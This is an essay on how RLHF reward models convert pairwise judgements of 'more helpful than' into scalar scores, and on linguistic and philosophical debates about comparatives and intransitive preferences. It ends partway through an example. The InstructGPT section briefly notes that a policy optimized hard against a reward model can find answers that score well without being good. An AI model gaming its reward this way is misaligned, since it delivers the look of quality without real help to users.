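# Representing comparative judgements such as "more helpful than" in learned reward models

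## How comparisons between answers become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on judgements from people or from other language models, usually judgements that one answer is better than another, and then use its scores to train the language model itself. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), RLHF underlies GPT-4, Claude and other leading models.

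To turn judgements about pairs of answers into scores for individual answers, developers assume that each answer has some amount of quality and that a judge in effect compares the two amounts. This assumption often works well enough, but even sensible judges can have patterns of preference that no set of scores fits.

### The pipeline

The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and Atari games, not language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. They showed a person two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical choice took three to five seconds. With about 900 of these choices, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

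In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a starting policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

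For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking was an efficient way to gather comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a language model. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number, the scalar reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The reward depends on the prompt and that answer, but not on any other answer.

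Finally, they trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 more prompts, which needed no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers added a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, because a policy optimized heavily against a reward model can find answers that score well without being good. Contractors preferred answers from the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to those from GPT-3 85% of the time.

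The method has changed less than the models around it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a transformer, the usual language-model architecture, whose output at the last token of the answer serves as the score. The labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that how much of each goes into the latest models is unknown outside the companies. Here, "judge" means the person or model that says which of two answers is better.

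Some interfaces let a judge say how strongly she prefers an answer, but developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training the reward model. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on Claude. The researchers reduced its eight grades to two labels, chosen and rejected, for the reward model.

### Why judges compare instead of giving marks

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on judges' rankings of answers. They also collected marks out of seven, and training the model to predict those would have been simpler.

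Researchers usually collect comparisons instead of scores because people use marking scales differently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, participants can differ a good deal in how they use a scale, and the same participant can use it differently from day to day. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs.

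People can judge more accurately when they compare two things than when they score each one, even though two scores contain at least as much information as a comparison, since anyone can check which score is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others picked the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time on every task. For city distances, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers.

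The gap was much smaller on the two tasks that most resemble judging a chatbot's answers. It was 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines, and 22% against 27% for rating the relevance of image search results. (Neither task has a right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants.)

Language models that act as judges also agree more often when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models judged six candidate answers to each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two answers was better 87.7% of the time when they compared each answer with a human reference, and 74.6% of the time when they scored each answer separately. The comparisons also matched a majority of human rankers more often, 73% of the time against 63–69% for the separate scores.

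Shah and colleagues suggest that they got this result because people do not compare two things by giving each a number and seeing which is larger. The next step of the pipeline, however, trains a scalar reward model, which describes judges as if they did exactly that. The model can still fit a judge's choices even if she never had any scores in mind, but that fit needs checking.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. A single comparison carries one bit of information and doesn't show how good either answer is. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. It is also not obvious that comparisons produce better reward models than ratings do when both are available. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA researchers wrote that nobody had shown either kind of data to be better on matched data. They collected both for the same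 answers and combined them.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, it reads:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is a preference probability, the chance that a judge drawn from the relevant group prefers y₁ to y₂. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 0.69, y₁ wins two times in three. If it is higher by 1, y₁ wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The gap between the rewards equals the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that y₁ wins. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference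 between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Probabilities are needed because judges disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied the training data about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time.

Training adjusts the network until the probabilities computed from its rewards match the recorded choices as closely as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every answer's reward would change no prediction, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scale to make the contractors' own written answers average zero.

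*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists limits of the formula, including that it doesn't allow for ties and assumes that preferences are transitive. Ties are easy to handle by counting each one as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, but the transitivity assumption is harder to get around.

### Three answers that beat one another in a circle

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C. A cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, violates transitivity. Scalar rewards always give transitive preferences, because if A's reward is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's.

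Suppose a user asks why ice floats on water, and a language model produces three answers. Answer A is a correct paragraph, dense with talk of hydrogen bonds and crystal lattices. Answer B is long and patient, full of everyday comparisons, and gets one figure wrong. Answer C is a single readable sentence that puts it all down to trapped air, which is mistaken. A judge could reasonably rank them like this:

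| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Now take the answers two at a time and see which one each criterion favours:

| Pair | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Favoured by two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A |
| B against C | B | B | C | B |
| C against A | A | C | C | C |

A judge who picks whichever answer is better on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though she applies the same rule each time and makes no mistake. Raheja and Pochhi similarly say that cycles in human preferences arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

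The same circle appears with three judges who each rank the answers consistently. Suppose one cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity, and the third only about brevity. Two of the three could prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. A judge drawn at random from the group would then have each of these preferences with probability 2/3.

No rewards can reproduce those figures. For A to beat B two times in three, A's reward must be 0.69 higher than B's. B also beats C two times in three, so B's reward must be 0.69 higher than C's. A's reward is then 1.39 higher than C's. The formula therefore predicts that A beats C four times in five, but among the three judges A beats C only one time in three.

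### What the comparison might depend on

How much information a single number loses depends on what goes into a judgement like "more helpful than". The ice example can illustrate three possibilities.

The comparison may reduce to one number per answer, even when judges care about many things at once, as long as they add them up in a fixed way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes the ideal scalar reward as a weighted sum of an answer's scores on separate dimensions. If a first place in the table earns three points, a second two and a third one, every answer totals six. A judge who adds up these points would call it a three-way tie. If she counted accuracy double, the totals would be 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, which gives a clear order. Neither method produces a cycle.

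A comparison may instead depend on several features of each answer, as it does for the judge who counts criteria. Her choice depends only on the two answers, but she has to compare them on all three criteria, and no total computed beforehand for each answer can replace that comparison. An ordinary label does not help much in identifying such a judge, because it records which answer won but not which criterion decided it. Some newer reward models give each answer several numbers, or read both answers together without scoring either one separately.

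Or the comparison may depend on something besides the two answers, such as who is judging. One number per answer fully captures the preferences of each of the three single-minded judges, and the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. But we can't tell from the pooled votes that the judges differed, because a single judge who used one randomly chosen criterion each time would produce the same 2/3 for every pair.

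The judge's identity is only one such outside influence. A Bradley–Terry model gives an answer the same reward whatever it is compared with, but real preferences may depend on the alternatives. Lambert adds that preferences can also be affected by how an interface displays the choices, and can shift as a judge labels many examples in a row. Showing answers in pairs may itself affect judgements. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs, and the resulting orders disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Random choices between two answers would disagree only half the time, so tied scores probably account for part of that figure. *Peering Through Preferences* attributes the disagreement to annotators attending to different qualities of an answer when they see another one beside it.

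## What "more helpful than" means

A scalar reward model treats "more helpful than" like "taller than", as a comparison of how much of some quantity each thing has. Linguists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether even "taller than" works this way. Some hold that a comparative compares two points on a scale, while others hold that speakers need only the ability to sort things into tall and not tall, without a scale.

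Most of this work concerns adjectives like "tall", which depend on a single measurement. "Helpful" is more like "clever" or "healthy", which depend on several things. For reward models, that difference matters more than the choice between the two accounts.

### Comparing points or sorting things

The degree account is named after degrees, the linguistic term for points on a scale. *Measurement scales in natural language* (Solt, 2014) describes a scale as a set of degrees, an ordering of them, and a dimension such as height. A measure function assigns each thing its degree. "Anna is taller than Zoe" is true if Anna's degree of height is above Zoe's, and one answer is more helpful than another if its degree of helpfulness is higher.

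Unlike the comparative, the plain adjective requires a standard that depends on context. Anna is tall if her height reaches the standard. The same man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Many degree theorists suppose that "tall" comes with a silent grammatical element that supplies the standard.

Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, derived the meaning of "taller" from the meaning of "tall", because English builds the word "taller" out of "tall". On his account, "tall" sorts the members of a comparison class, the set of things under discussion, into those that count as tall and those that count as not tall, though some may be undecided. One thing is taller than another if there is at least one comparison class in which the first counts as tall and the second as not tall. For example, "an" is a longer word than "a". Neither is long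 by the standards of English, but among words of one or two letters, "an" is long and "a" is not.

Suppose the user cares only about clarity in the three answers about why ice floats, so that "helpful" just means "clear". On the degree account, each answer has a place on a scale of clarity, say B at 8, C at 5 and A at 2, so B is more helpful than C, and C is more helpful than A.

On Klein's account, we sort the answers without giving them numbers:

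| Comparison class | Helpful | Undecided | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B | C | A |
| B and C | B | | C |
| C and A | C | | A |

In the first row, B is more helpful than A. In the second, B is more helpful than C, and in the third, C is more helpful than A. The order is the same. C can count as helpful next to A and unhelpful next to B without contradiction. On Klein's account, the other answers under discussion affect whether an answer is helpful, but not whether it is more helpful than another answer.

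### What stops the sorting from going in a circle

Klein's rule does not produce an order by itself. If people could sort each class however they liked, B might count as helpful and A as unhelpful in one class, and the reverse in another, so each would be more helpful than the other.

Klein therefore requires sorting to meet two conditions within any one context. The first is consistency. If u counts as helpful and v does not in some class, then in every other class that contains both, u must count as helpful if v does, and v must count as unhelpful if u does. The second is informativity. Any class that contains such a pair must have at least one member that counts as helpful and at least one that counts as unhelpful.

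Together these conditions rule out cycles. Suppose u is more helpful than v, v is more helpful than w, and we sort all three as helpful or unhelpful. By informativity, at least one counts as helpful. If w does, consistency makes v helpful too, and if v is helpful, so is u. So u is always helpful. The same reasoning in reverse makes w unhelpful. Sorting the three therefore separates u from w, so u is more helpful than w.

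A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each choice sorts a class of two, but if she sorts all three answers together, she has to break one of the conditions. If she calls any answer helpful, consistency requires her to call the answer that beats it helpful too, so she ends up calling all three helpful, which violates informativity. Calling it a three-way tie also violates informativity. If she calls A helpful and B and C unhelpful, she reverses her earlier judgement that C beats A.

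Van Rooij's *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons* sets out a related set of constraints from the logician Johan van Benthem. No Reversal requires that if one class separates two things by counting the first as helpful and the second as not, no other class does the opposite. Upward Difference requires that if a class separates any of its members, every larger class containing it also separates some of its members. Downward Difference requires that if a class separates two things, every subset of it that contains both separates some of its members.

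Van Benthem's constraints give a stronger result than Klein's. They rule out cycles and also make the comparative a strict weak order, which means that if u beats v, any third thing loses to u or beats v, or both. Klein's conditions guarantee this only for adjectives like "tall". For adjectives like "clever", they allow pairs that nobody can rank.

### Building a scale from comparisons

In the 1970s, the philosopher Max Cresswell proposed starting with comparisons and constructing the scale from them. Two things compare alike if each beats whatever the other beats and loses to whatever the other loses to. A degree is a group of things that compare alike. Anna's height, for example, is the set of everyone exactly as tall as Anna. One group ranks above another if its members beat the other group's members.

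Suppose we add a fourth answer about ice, D, which rewords B and is just as clear. The user who cares only about clarity ranks B and D together first, then C, then A. We can number these groups 3, 2 and 1, and we can number any strict weak order on a finite set of answers this way. The numbers 50, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters. This is called an ordinal scale.

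The grouping doesn't remove cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer is in its own group, and the three groups form the same cycle.

Klein thought that Cresswell's argument was circular, because Cresswell used "taller than" to define degrees and then used degrees to explain "taller than". He also thought it an implausible description of what people do. To tell whether Bill is taller than Tom, we would have to find their degrees of tallness by comparing everyone with everyone else, when we could just stand Bill next to Tom. Klein still recovered degrees from comparisons by much the same grouping, but he didn't treat them as essential to explaining what comparatives mean.

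An ordinal scale cannot support every comparison that people make. "Three centimetres taller" needs an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful, and "twice as tall" needs a ratio scale, with a true zero as well. Length has a ratio scale because we can lay two rods end to end and add their lengths, but there is no obvious equivalent for adding the helpfulness of two answers. Solt notes that people say "twice as beautiful" but find "2.14 times as beautiful" odd, and "helpful" seems to behave the same way. Differences between Bradley–Terry rewards do have a precise meaning, but they measure how often one answer is preferred to another, and we can't read them as amounts of helpfulness without a further assumption.

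### The evidence for each account

Klein's account fits the way languages form comparatives. He cites a survey of 123 languages in which the comparative was sometimes marked relative to the plain adjective, as "taller" is relative to "tall", but never the reverse. Kennedy, who favours the degree account, concedes a related point in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*. If "tall" contains a silent element that supplies a standard, we would expect some language to pronounce it. Linguists know of no language that requires a pronounced one, and Kennedy calls this deeply mysterious for the degree account.

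Some languages may do without degrees. In Motu, spoken in Papua New Guinea, speakers express that Mary is taller than Frank by saying that Mary is tall but Frank is short. Solt reports that linguists who compared 14 languages found no sign in Motu of words that refer to degrees, such as an equivalent of "2 cm taller". They suggested that the Motu sentence is true if there is some context in which Mary counts as tall and Frank as short, which is close to Klein's rule.

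The main evidence for degrees comes from antonyms. Kennedy (1999) points out in *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions* that "the space telescope is longer than it is wide" is a good sentence, but "Alice is shorter than Carmen is tall" is odd. On Klein's account, a comparison with two adjectives is true if some modifier, such as "very", holds of the first side but not the second. The account therefore predicts that if Alice is very short and Carmen is not very tall, the odd sentence is true and natural.

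Kennedy explains the oddness by treating degrees as stretches of a scale. Carmen's tallness is the stretch from the bottom of the scale up to her height, and Alice's shortness is the stretch from her height upwards without end. These are different kinds of stretch, and no ordering covers both. This explanation needs degrees, and Kennedy argues that theories without them can only stipulate the result.

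He also discusses an acceptable sentence that uses antonyms, "the Red Sox are more legitimate than the Orioles are fraudulent". If it is true, the Red Sox are legitimate and the Orioles are fraudulent. Klein's rule doesn't explain this, because the modifier that separates the two teams need not match the ordinary standards for either word. On the degree account, the sentence compares how far each team exceeds its own standard, so both must exceed it.

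Kennedy's later survey adds a problem about small differences. If Kim is five millimetres taller than Lee, "Kim is taller than Lee" is acceptable, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" is not. On Klein's account, the first sentence is true because Kim counts as tall and Lee does not within some comparison class. It is hard to see why "compared to Lee" cannot pick out that class.

For English, the evidence from antonyms and small differences seems stronger to me than the evidence from word formation, which shows only that the plain adjective looks simpler. But the first kind of evidence mostly concerns adjectives with one dimension. It suggests that English speakers use scales of height, and doesn't show that there is a single scale of helpfulness.

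### Adjectives with several dimensions

Klein uses "clever" as an example of an adjective with several criteria. Suppose cleverness depends on skill with numbers and skill with people, and that Sue is better with numbers and Dick with people. If both skills matter and there is no accepted way to weigh them, Klein holds that "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. It becomes true if the conversation is only about skill with numbers, and false if it is only about skill with people. Klein's conditions still apply, so "clever" can leave pairs unranked but cannot produce cycles.

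The ice answers work the same way, because accuracy, clarity and brevity each put them in a different order. If all three criteria matter and cannot be weighed against each other, then on Klein's treatment none of the answers is more helpful than another. A judge could still produce a cycle if she changed context between comparisons, comparing A with B on accuracy, B with C on clarity, and C with A on brevity.

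Van Rooij thinks speakers often want more than this. If Sue is slightly worse than John with numbers but much better with people, he would call Sue cleverer. He adds that economists widely accept that "more useful than" is at least a strict weak order. To get such an order, we need a rule that combines the dimensions. We could rank things by the most important dimension and use the others only to break ties, judge each thing by its worst dimension, or add up weighted scores.

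The rules that use the worst dimension or a weighted sum need scores that we can compare across dimensions. When first, second and third place on each criterion earned three, two and one points, the ice answers tied at six. If the points for accuracy are instead 30, 2 and 1, A leads by 33 to 6, although the order on every criterion is unchanged. If we know only the order on accuracy, we have no basis for choosing between the two sets of points.

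The dimensions may also have different kinds of scale. We can count an answer's factual errors, but we may only be able to rank answers by clarity. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that plausible requirements for combining such dimensions contradict one another.

Voting has a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply this kind of result to adjectives, with dimensions in place of voters. They conclude that the context often allows several ways of combining the dimensions, so comparatives such as "healthier than" are often vague. *Semantic Indecision* (2017),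 a University of Chicago dissertation, goes further and treats the effects of vagueness as analogous to voting cycles.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden distinguish vagueness from Klein's kind of gap. Suppose Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. Imagine a row of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is clearly less healthy than Bill, the last clearly is not, and for some in between it is unclear. Klein would say that neither person in an unclear case is healthier. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of them is at least as healthy as the other, but that it is indeterminate which.

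They also object to the standard degree account, because it assumes a single ordering of degrees and doesn't say how the dimensions produce it. Kennedy has suggested that a word like "large", applied to a city, measures either population or area on any one occasion. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that people can use the word for both at once.

### What to expect of a learned reward

These linguists were not writing about reward models, so applying their accounts to training is an inference.

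If the degree account of "helpful" is right, a reward model estimates a measure function. Each answer has a degree of helpfulness before anyone compares it with another, and the labels are noisy measurements of those degrees. Cycles in the labels should mostly disappear with more labels, unless judges are measuring different things. The learned scale would still lack a standard, because its zero point is arbitrary. The rewards could therefore rank answers without showing whether any of them is helpful.

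On Klein's account, a label records how a judge sorted a class of two, and a scalar reward summarises many such sortings. Klein's conditions hold only within one context, but a labelling project collects judgements from many people in many contexts. A developer could test whether the conditions hold by asking judges to compare answers in pairs and then in threes, and checking whether any preferences reverse. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected can't be used for this test, because comparisons read off a ranking are always transitive, even if the contractor would have judged the pairs differently when shown them separately.

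Both accounts lead us to expect transitive judgements when "helpful" has one dimension. With several dimensions, a scalar reward can fail to represent the judgements even when they contain no cycle. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B because half care most about accuracy and half about clarity, and E is A with a typing error corrected. Nearly everyone, say 95%, prefers E to A, but the correction hardly affects the choice between accuracy and clarity, so judges still split about evenly between E and B.

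A Bradley–Terry model that fits the even split gives A and B the same reward. If it also fits the 95%, it must predict that E beats B 95% of the time. The model treats A and B as exactly equal in helpfulness, although judges only found them hard to rank. If they were exactly equal, even a small improvement to one would have made judges clearly prefer it.

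## Whether helpfulness belongs to the answer alone

Whether Anna is taller than Zoe depends only on their heights, not on who measures them or who else is in the room. A scalar reward treats helpfulness the same way, so for a given prompt, an answer's score doesn't depend on who reads it or which answer it is compared with.

Giving each answer a single helpfulness score fails if helpfulness depends on something outside the answer. It also fails if helpfulness depends only on the answer but the answer's merits don't reduce to one number. Philosophers who debate whether "better than" is transitive have often treated these two possibilities as one, but recent work separates them.

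### Helpful to whom, and for what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the example of mass and weight. An astronaut's mass is an intrinsic property because it depends only on her, while her weight is relational because it also depends on the planet or moon she is standing on. In the philosopher David Lewis's test, perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in other properties if their surroundings differ. If the astronaut is on Earth, a duplicate of her on the Moon would have the same mass but about a sixth of the weight.

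(Some relations hold between the parts of a single thing, as when a person has longer legs than arms. "Relational" here covers only relations to something outside the thing.)

Relations between two things divide similarly into internal and external. A relation is internal if the intrinsic properties of the two things determine whether it holds, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) credits to David Armstrong. If two objects are both cubes, they have the same shape, so "same shape as" is internal. The distance between them is external, because moving one cube doesn't change the shape or size of either. "Taller than" is internal, because two people's heights determine whether it holds.

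By Lewis's test, helpfulness is relational, like weight. If a chemistry student and a seven-year-old receive identical copies of answer A, the correct but dense paragraph about why ice floats, it helps the student but not the child.

"Answer A is helpful" is incomplete until we know whom the answer helps and what that person wants to do. This is easy to miss because the sentence has the same grammar as "answer A is short". The chemistry student may find A more helpful than B when she revises for an exam, but find B more helpful when she has to explain floating ice to her little brother. The texts are the same in both cases, so "more helpful than" is not an internal relation between them.

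A prompt can specify the reader and purpose that a judgement of helpfulness depends on. "Explain to a seven-year-old why ice floats" specifies both, and the scalar reward r(x, y) can reflect them because the prompt x is one of its inputs. When the prompt is only "Why does ice float?", each judge has to imagine a reader, and two judges who imagine different readers can disagree even if both assess the answers perfectly.

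Once we specify the reader and the purpose, an answer's helpfulness may depend only on its text. The encyclopedia article *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties* describes a similar case, a key's power to open a certain kind of lock. This power seems to involve locks, yet a key could have it even if it were alone in the world. In the same way, a text could have the power to help a seven-year-old who wanted to know why ice floats, even if no child ever read it.

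A relational property can fit on a scale. An object's weight on the Earth's surface depends on the Earth as well as the object, but "heavier than" is still transitive. *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz, 2022) makes the same point with baseball. Suppose we rank teams by how many games they have won against the others in a group. A team's total depends on the other teams, so it isn't intrinsic. But the total stays the same whichever team we compare it with, so the ranking is transitive.

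The parallel with weight fails when the reader changes. Moving everything to the Moon divides all the weights by the same factor and keeps their order, but changing the reader from the student to the child reverses the order of A and B. A single score per answer therefore cannot give both orders.

### Whether the alternative matters

An answer's helpfulness may also depend on the answer it is compared with. The philosopher Larry Temkin has studied the equivalent question about "better than". His article *Rethinking the Good* (2014), drawn from his book of the same name, contrasts two views of what makes one outcome better than another.

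On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We can weigh each outcome's equality, welfare and so on by itself to arrive at a degree of goodness, which Temkin represents with a number or a range of numbers. Better outcomes have higher numbers, so "better than" is transitive.

Two other principles follow from the Internal Aspects View. The first is that how A compares with B doesn't depend on whether C is available. The second is that if A and B are equally good, each compares with any third thing in the same way. The judges who found answers A and B hard to rank clearly preferred the corrected answer E to A but not to B. If their even split between A and B means that the two are equally good, these preferences break the second principle.

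On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on which alternative an outcome is compared with. The same outcome A can therefore have one value when compared with B and another when compared with C. Transitivity is then not guaranteed, because A might beat B on one set of factors and lose to C on another, even if B beats C.

Temkin supports the Essentially Comparative View with spectrum arguments, which he credits to Stuart Rachels. One of them goes as follows.

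1. Offer people a choice between a pain and a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone picks the shorter, sharper one.
2. Offer a choice between two very long lives. One contains 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which a pill then makes the person forget. The other contains 16 bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone picks the second, however long the lives are.
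3. Imagine a row of very long lives with 15 bites a month. The first also contains two years of torture, the second four years of slightly milder pain, and the third eight years of pain milder still. By the end of the row, the pain is no worse than one extra bite a month, and it lasts for most or all of the life.
4. By the choice in step 1, the first life is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and so on along the row.
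5. If "better than" is transitive, the first life is better than the last.
6. But the last life is in effect the one with 16 bites a month, and by the choice in step 2 it is better than the first.

Temkin argues that people use different criteria for near and distant comparisons. When they compare neighbours in the row, they roughly multiply the intensity of the pain by its duration. When they compare the two ends, they don't, because one pain would ruin years of a life and the other would hardly affect it.

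He used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now says only that we must give up transitivity or one of the two common judgements, and that he can't decide which.

The argument depends heavily on those judgements. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the people he has asked agree with each one, but these were mostly lecture audiences, and he reports no controlled survey. The lives are also hard to imagine. If the row has a hundred lives and the pain lasts twice as long in each as in the one before, the last must go on for about 10³⁰ years. Temkin replies that a similar argument works with many people living at the same time. The philosopher Michael Huemer distrusts both versions because our feelings don't grow in proportion to large quantities. A billion years of pain may be a thousand times worse than a million, but it doesn't feel a thousand times worse.

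Much everyday reasoning relies on transitivity. Temkin describes a buyer who finds the best of seven cars with six comparisons, dropping the loser each time. This works only if no dropped car could beat the eventual winner. If someone used the method on the three ice answers, with their circular preferences, the result would depend on which pair she compared first, because the last answer to enter always wins. If she began with A and B, she would keep A and then replace it with C. Beginning with B and C would lead to A, and beginning with C and A would lead to B.

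### Whether transitivity is true by definition

Some philosophers think no example could refute the transitivity of "better than", because it follows from the meaning of the words. Temkin names John Broome as one of them, and Huemer is another. Huemer argues that "X is better than Y" just means that X has a higher degree of goodness than Y, and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing, not a relation between it and something else. He concludes that "better than" is transitive because "higher than" is. He accepts that someone could have a concept that works as Temkin describes, but he doesn't think goodness is such a concept.

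Huemer starts by applying the degree account of comparatives to "good". Temkin grants that people can use "better" in this way. In the sense he has in mind, though, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A above B, given every factor that matters to that comparison. Whether "better" in this sense is transitive depends on which factors matter to which comparisons, and a definition can't settle that.

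Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argues against Broome that not all comparatives are transitive. His example is "yellower or greener than", applied to objects with two colours. Suppose X and Z both have a strong yellow and a pale green, while Y has a pale yellow and a strong green. Y is yellower or greener than X because it is greener, and Z is yellower or greener than Y because it is yellower. But Z is not yellower or greener than X, because their colours are the same.

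Huemer could reply that "yellower or greener" joins two comparatives, whereas "better" is a single comparative. This reply is harder to make for "more helpful than", because helpfulness combines several criteria.

Even if Huemer is right about the words, his argument doesn't remove cycles from training data. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would be misusing "more helpful than", but her labels would still contain the cycle. The usual argument in economics that such preferences are irrational doesn't remove the cycle either. If she held C, she would pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay a third time to get C back. This gives her a reason to change her preferences, but a reward model learns from the preferences she has.

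### Cycles from features that never change

Temkin attributed cycles to the Essentially Comparative View. Persson accepts this for some cases but thinks spectrum arguments have another source. The same factors, the intensity and duration of the pain, seem to apply all along the row of lives, and both are features of the pain itself.

His explanation is that pain is less finely graded than its physical cause. Suppose a person can feel a difference between two painful stimuli only if they differ by at least two units of intensity. X has one unit, Y has two and Z has three. X and Y feel the same to her, and so do Y and Z, but Z hurts more than X. If Y is also slightly shorter than X, and Z slightly shorter than Y, then Y is better than X because it hurts the same amount and ends sooner, and Z is better than Y for the same reason. But Z can still be worse than X, if the extra pain outweighs the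 shorter duration.

Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, objects that if Y's value depends only on its own features, Y has just one value, so it can't match both X and Z, whose values differ. Someone who judges that Y matches both is either making a mistake, as people do when an optical illusion makes equal lines look unequal, or assessing Y differently beside X than beside Z, which is the Essentially Comparative View again. Temkin adds that nobody had offered even a rough sketch of an Internal Aspects View that doesn't represent values as numbers on a line.

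Muñoz later supplied one. He separates three claims in Temkin's description of the Internal Aspects View. V_B(A) denotes the value of A when we compare it with B.

- Scores: A is better than B exactly when V_B(A) is higher than V_A(B).
- Internal Scoring: V_B(A) = V_C(A), so A's value stays the same whatever we compare it with.
- 1D Scoring: we can assign a number to each value so that higher values always get higher numbers.

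Together the three claims guarantee transitivity. Internal Scoring gives A, B and C one value each, and 1D Scoring gives each value a number, so the order is transitive for the same reason that an order by scalar rewards is. The proof fails without 1D Scoring, because a value could then be a list of numbers, one for each way of being good, and we would need a rule for when one list is higher than another.

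If the rule is to add up the numbers, we are back to one number per thing. Muñoz instead uses majority rule, on which a list is higher if it is higher in most places. Applied to the ice answers, with the same points as before for first, second and third place, it gives this:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Wins by majority against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |
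| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | A |

Each answer's three scores stay the same throughout. The judge who counts criteria always uses the same ones, gives them equal weight in the count, and can score every answer before she sees the others, but her preferences still form a cycle.

Muñoz doesn't defend majority rule as an account of value. He thinks it would be ridiculous to insist that something slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third must be better overall. For example, C beats A on clarity and brevity, but its explanation of why ice floats is wrong. Majority rule might describe how a hurried judge chooses, but it is a poor account of what helps people.

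More sensible rules can produce cycles too. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield invents the word "ertnog" for one such rule. One thing is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if it is heavier. Take three objects that are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The first is more ertnog than the second, and the second more ertnog than the third, because each is heavier and only an inch shorter. But the third is more ertnog than the first, because it is two inches taller.

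A judge comparing two answers could easily follow a rule of preferring the one with at least two fewer factual errors, or the shorter one if the difference is smaller than that.

| Draft | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 300 |
| Q | 1 | 200 |
| R | 2 | 100 |

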